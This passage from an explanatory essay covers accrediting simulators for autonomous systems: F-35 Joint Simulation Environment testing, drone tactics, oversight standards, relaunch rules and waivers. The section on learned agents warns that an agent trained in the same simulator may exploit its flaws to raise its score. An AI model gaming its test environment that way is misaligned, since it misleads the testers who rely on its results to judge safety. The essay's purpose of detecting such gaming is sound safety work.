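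By then, according to GAO's 2024 review, the factories had been working at or near the full rate for several years. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 990 aircraft by May 2024. GAO had warned in its 2022 review that the more aircraft the Pentagon bought before testing ended, the more it might have to spend on modifying them later. The accreditation process was fairly careful, but the decision it supported had already lost much of its effect. A bad result in the JSE could still have led to repairs or different tactics, but it would have come too late to prevent hundreds of untested aircraft from being built.

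The number of trials also limits what a team can conclude from them. If the F-35 had succeeded in all 22 cruise missile trials, the zero-failure formula would put its failure rate at no more than about 13 per cent, assuming the missions were a random sample. Trials with people in the cockpit happen in real time, so a team can't simply run another 3,000.

The tests covered software that Aviation Week called "soon-to-be-obsolete" in *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*. The next version that testers want to fly in the JSE first flew in December 2021. Engineers began adding the matching aircraft model to the simulator in August 2024, and DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 lists accreditation as planned for early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Elsewhere, the same report puts accreditation at both Patuxent River and a new site in Nevada in the summer of 2027. On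 either schedule, testers would get permission to test the software in the simulator roughly five years after its first flight.

The JSE also does not reproduce the effects of cyber attacks. DOT&E has recommended for several years that it do so during mission rehearsals, so that testers can see what an attack would do to a mission.

### Combat drones in the same simulator

The Navy has since used the JSE to develop tactics for pilots who fly with uncrewed combat aircraft. *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*, from the Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), describes F-35 pilots directing several simulated drones from touch-screen tablets while fighting complex threats. Fletcher (2026) reported the exercise on 9 January in *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*. According to NAVAIR, pilots can fly more sorties in the JSE in a week than on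 open-air ranges in a year.

The 2023 accreditation covered the F-35's initial tests, which didn't involve these drones. That doesn't make the new work improper, because people looking for promising tactics can tolerate more error than people deciding whether to buy an aircraft, provided they check the best ideas elsewhere. But the results depend on how the simulated drones behave. If they always obey at once and never lose their data link, the best tactic in the simulator may be to send them far ahead, where real drones would be out of contact. NAVAIR doesn't say which software controlled the drones, which tactics worked best, or how closely the drones' behaviour matched that of real ones.

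When a simulator works for one purpose, there is pressure to use it for others. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, quotes its commander, Trey Rawls, as saying that the JSE was designed for the F-35's tests but could support future testing and training for all new programmes. It may well become suitable for them, but each new use needs its own list of quantities and its own comparison with real data.

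### What a learned agent would add

Before the JSE could clear a learned agent to fly, the Pentagon would need evidence that the F-35's tests didn't have to supply.

A human pilot who sees a missile vanish from the display will suspect the simulator and report the problem. A learned agent won't, and it may exploit such flaws if it trained in the same simulator. Developers should therefore train the agent in an independent simulator, and testers would have to search the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) for flaws that raise the agent's score.

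The agent may also fly in ways for which nobody has validated the simulator. Flight data from human pilots cover the manoeuvres that human pilots choose, and an aircraft model that is accurate for those may be wrong for others, such as the outside turn that surprised the Have Remy crew. Engineers can check for this by comparing the agent's simulated speeds, angles and control movements with the flight records, and treating any run that goes outside the records as unvalidated.

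Sensors need more attention too. A radar picture that looks right to a pilot may lack the noise and false echoes that would mislead an agent reading the raw data. The agent also needs many more runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 random runs without a failure, nearly five times the number of trials flown in 2023. Most of these runs would have to use simulated pilots, instead of people in the cockpits, to give the orders, and testers would have to validate the simulated pilots as well.

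The best evidence would come from live flights whose results the JSE had predicted, including some in scenarios the agent had passed. Such flights are becoming possible. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software has flown several combat drones in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Even then, no test range could reproduce the dense air defences. For missions against those defences, the authority would have to accept a risk that nobody can measure in peacetime, or limit the agent to missions that testers can check.

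### What the rules ask for

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic tests showing that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt. After a change, engineers must repeat software tests to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive doesn't specify how accurate a simulator must be. It also excludes unarmed vehicles and cyberspace systems, so it wouldn't cover the survey vehicle or a hacking agent.

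Two DoD manuals from December 2024 describe part of the method. DoD Manual 5000.101 covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DoD Manual 5000.102 covers verification, validation and accreditation of the simulators that such tests use, and it ties accreditation to an intended use, as the F-35 committee did.

NASA published its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008 and issued revision B in 2024. The standard focuses mainly on what analysts tell the decision-maker. They must report how uncertain a result is and rate its credibility on factors such as the quality of the input data and how well the model has matched reality. A manager can still accept a poorly rated result, but can't easily claim not to have known about the weakness.

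The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations covers a different situation, where a manufacturer seeks approval from a public authority. Its guidelines for automated driving include a credibility assessment of virtual tests. The manufacturer documents its simulation tools, their limits, the competence of the people who use them, and comparisons with physical tests. The authority can examine this evidence and ask for physical tests of its own. Simulation is one part of the evidence, alongside audits, track tests and driving on real roads.

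All of these rules let the people applying them decide how accurate a simulator must be. That is right, because the 19 per cent limit applies to one current at one bend. But it also means that we can learn little about a simulator's accuracy just from knowing that it complies. The UN approach, which gives an outsider the strongest role, would suit language-model agents, because their developers now mostly judge their own simulated tests.

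### When to rehearse again

A launch rule says which changes cancel an earlier rehearsal. The survey company might adopt this one:

| What has changed | What the team repeats before launch |
|---|---|
| Any file in the agent programming, including new weights or a supplier's new model | All scenarios, with the count of clean random runs back at zero |
| The site, route, date or payload | New scenarios for the whole route, after a check that the mission is within the simulator's recorded limits |
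| Threat data, such as a ferry timetable or newly reported nets | Every scenario with that threat, and a new search for failures |
| The simulator | The comparison with real data for the parts affected, then every rehearsal that relied on them |
| Nothing, but 30 days have passed | Checksums, and a check for new charts and threat reports |

The second row would have covered ispace's late change of landing site. The first row is strict about learned agents because retraining can change their behaviour in any situation, including those unrelated to the reason for retraining. With hand-written code, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one function, so a team could reasonably allow fewer runs.

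Sometimes a team must launch before finishing its simulation runs. The waiver should come from someone who has the authority to accept the loss of the vehicle and isn't responsible for the schedule. It should apply to one launch, name the runs the team is skipping, and compare the risk of launching with the risk of the alternative. Deep Space 1's managers made such a comparison when they flew with a known, rare deadlock because they trusted an untested repair even less. Directive 3000.09 allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive its senior review of new autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need, but not to waive the legal review.

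The team should store the simulator's prediction before each launch and compare it with the real trace afterwards. It should use data from some missions to correct the simulator and reserve data from others to test the corrected version. Even a successful mission can end an accreditation. If the vehicle returns safely but measured a current 0.08 metres per second stronger than the simulated one, the margin at the nets is gone and the next launch has to wait.

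This loop costs money that programmes often fail to set aside. DOT&E complained in 2020 that F-35 planners were doing little to collect flight data for validating the JSE's later versions. Five years later it was still reporting delays in funding and fitting the instruments that test aircraft need.

### Is accreditation too slow?

Critics of accreditation can cite the JSE as an example of how slow it is. The F-35 programme planned to release new software every six months, and DOT&E wanted an accredited simulator for each release. One accreditation took years, and the next will come about five years after the software it covers first flew. The X-62A team retrained its agents daily, and those agents would never have flown if every update had needed a newly accredited simulator. Delay is also risky, because until an update is approved, the agent keeps its known faults and uses old tactics against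 new threats.

An update to the agent doesn't have to change the simulator. Accreditation covers a simulator for a particular use, so if a new version of the survey agent has the same sensors and stays within the recorded limits, the team only has to repeat the rehearsal, which takes less than a day. This works less well for the JSE, where the aircraft's software is part of the aircraft model, so every release changes the simulator. Designers of new simulators can avoid much of this problem by keeping the agent separate from the models of the vehicle and the world.

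The checking was not the only cause of the F-35's delays. The software that first flew in 2021 needed at least 13 builds instead of the planned three. Licensing problems held up new versions of the aircraft model, and DOT&E calls it "unacceptable" that the programme has contracted for only one more version after next year's. GAO argued in 2025 that the programme could deliver new capabilities faster if it made more use of digital models that developers can test in simulation. On that view, the Pentagon would have saved time by investing in the simulator earlier.

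Frequent updates are also a reason for more checking. In fiscal 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on that same F-35 software, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. Automated rehearsals after every build are good at finding this kind of fault, because the team already has a scenario that the old version passed.

The strongest reply is that the X-62A's engineers could change the agents overnight because they left the safety trips alone. A team can spend months validating a small, stable guard and the simulator used to test it, then update the agent behind it as often as it likes. The agent may still fail its mission, but the guard limits the harm. This works only if the vehicle has somewhere safe to go when the guard takes over. The X-62A has a pilot on board and thousands of feet of air below it. The survey vehicle's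 obvious refuge is the surface, where it could collide with a ferry.
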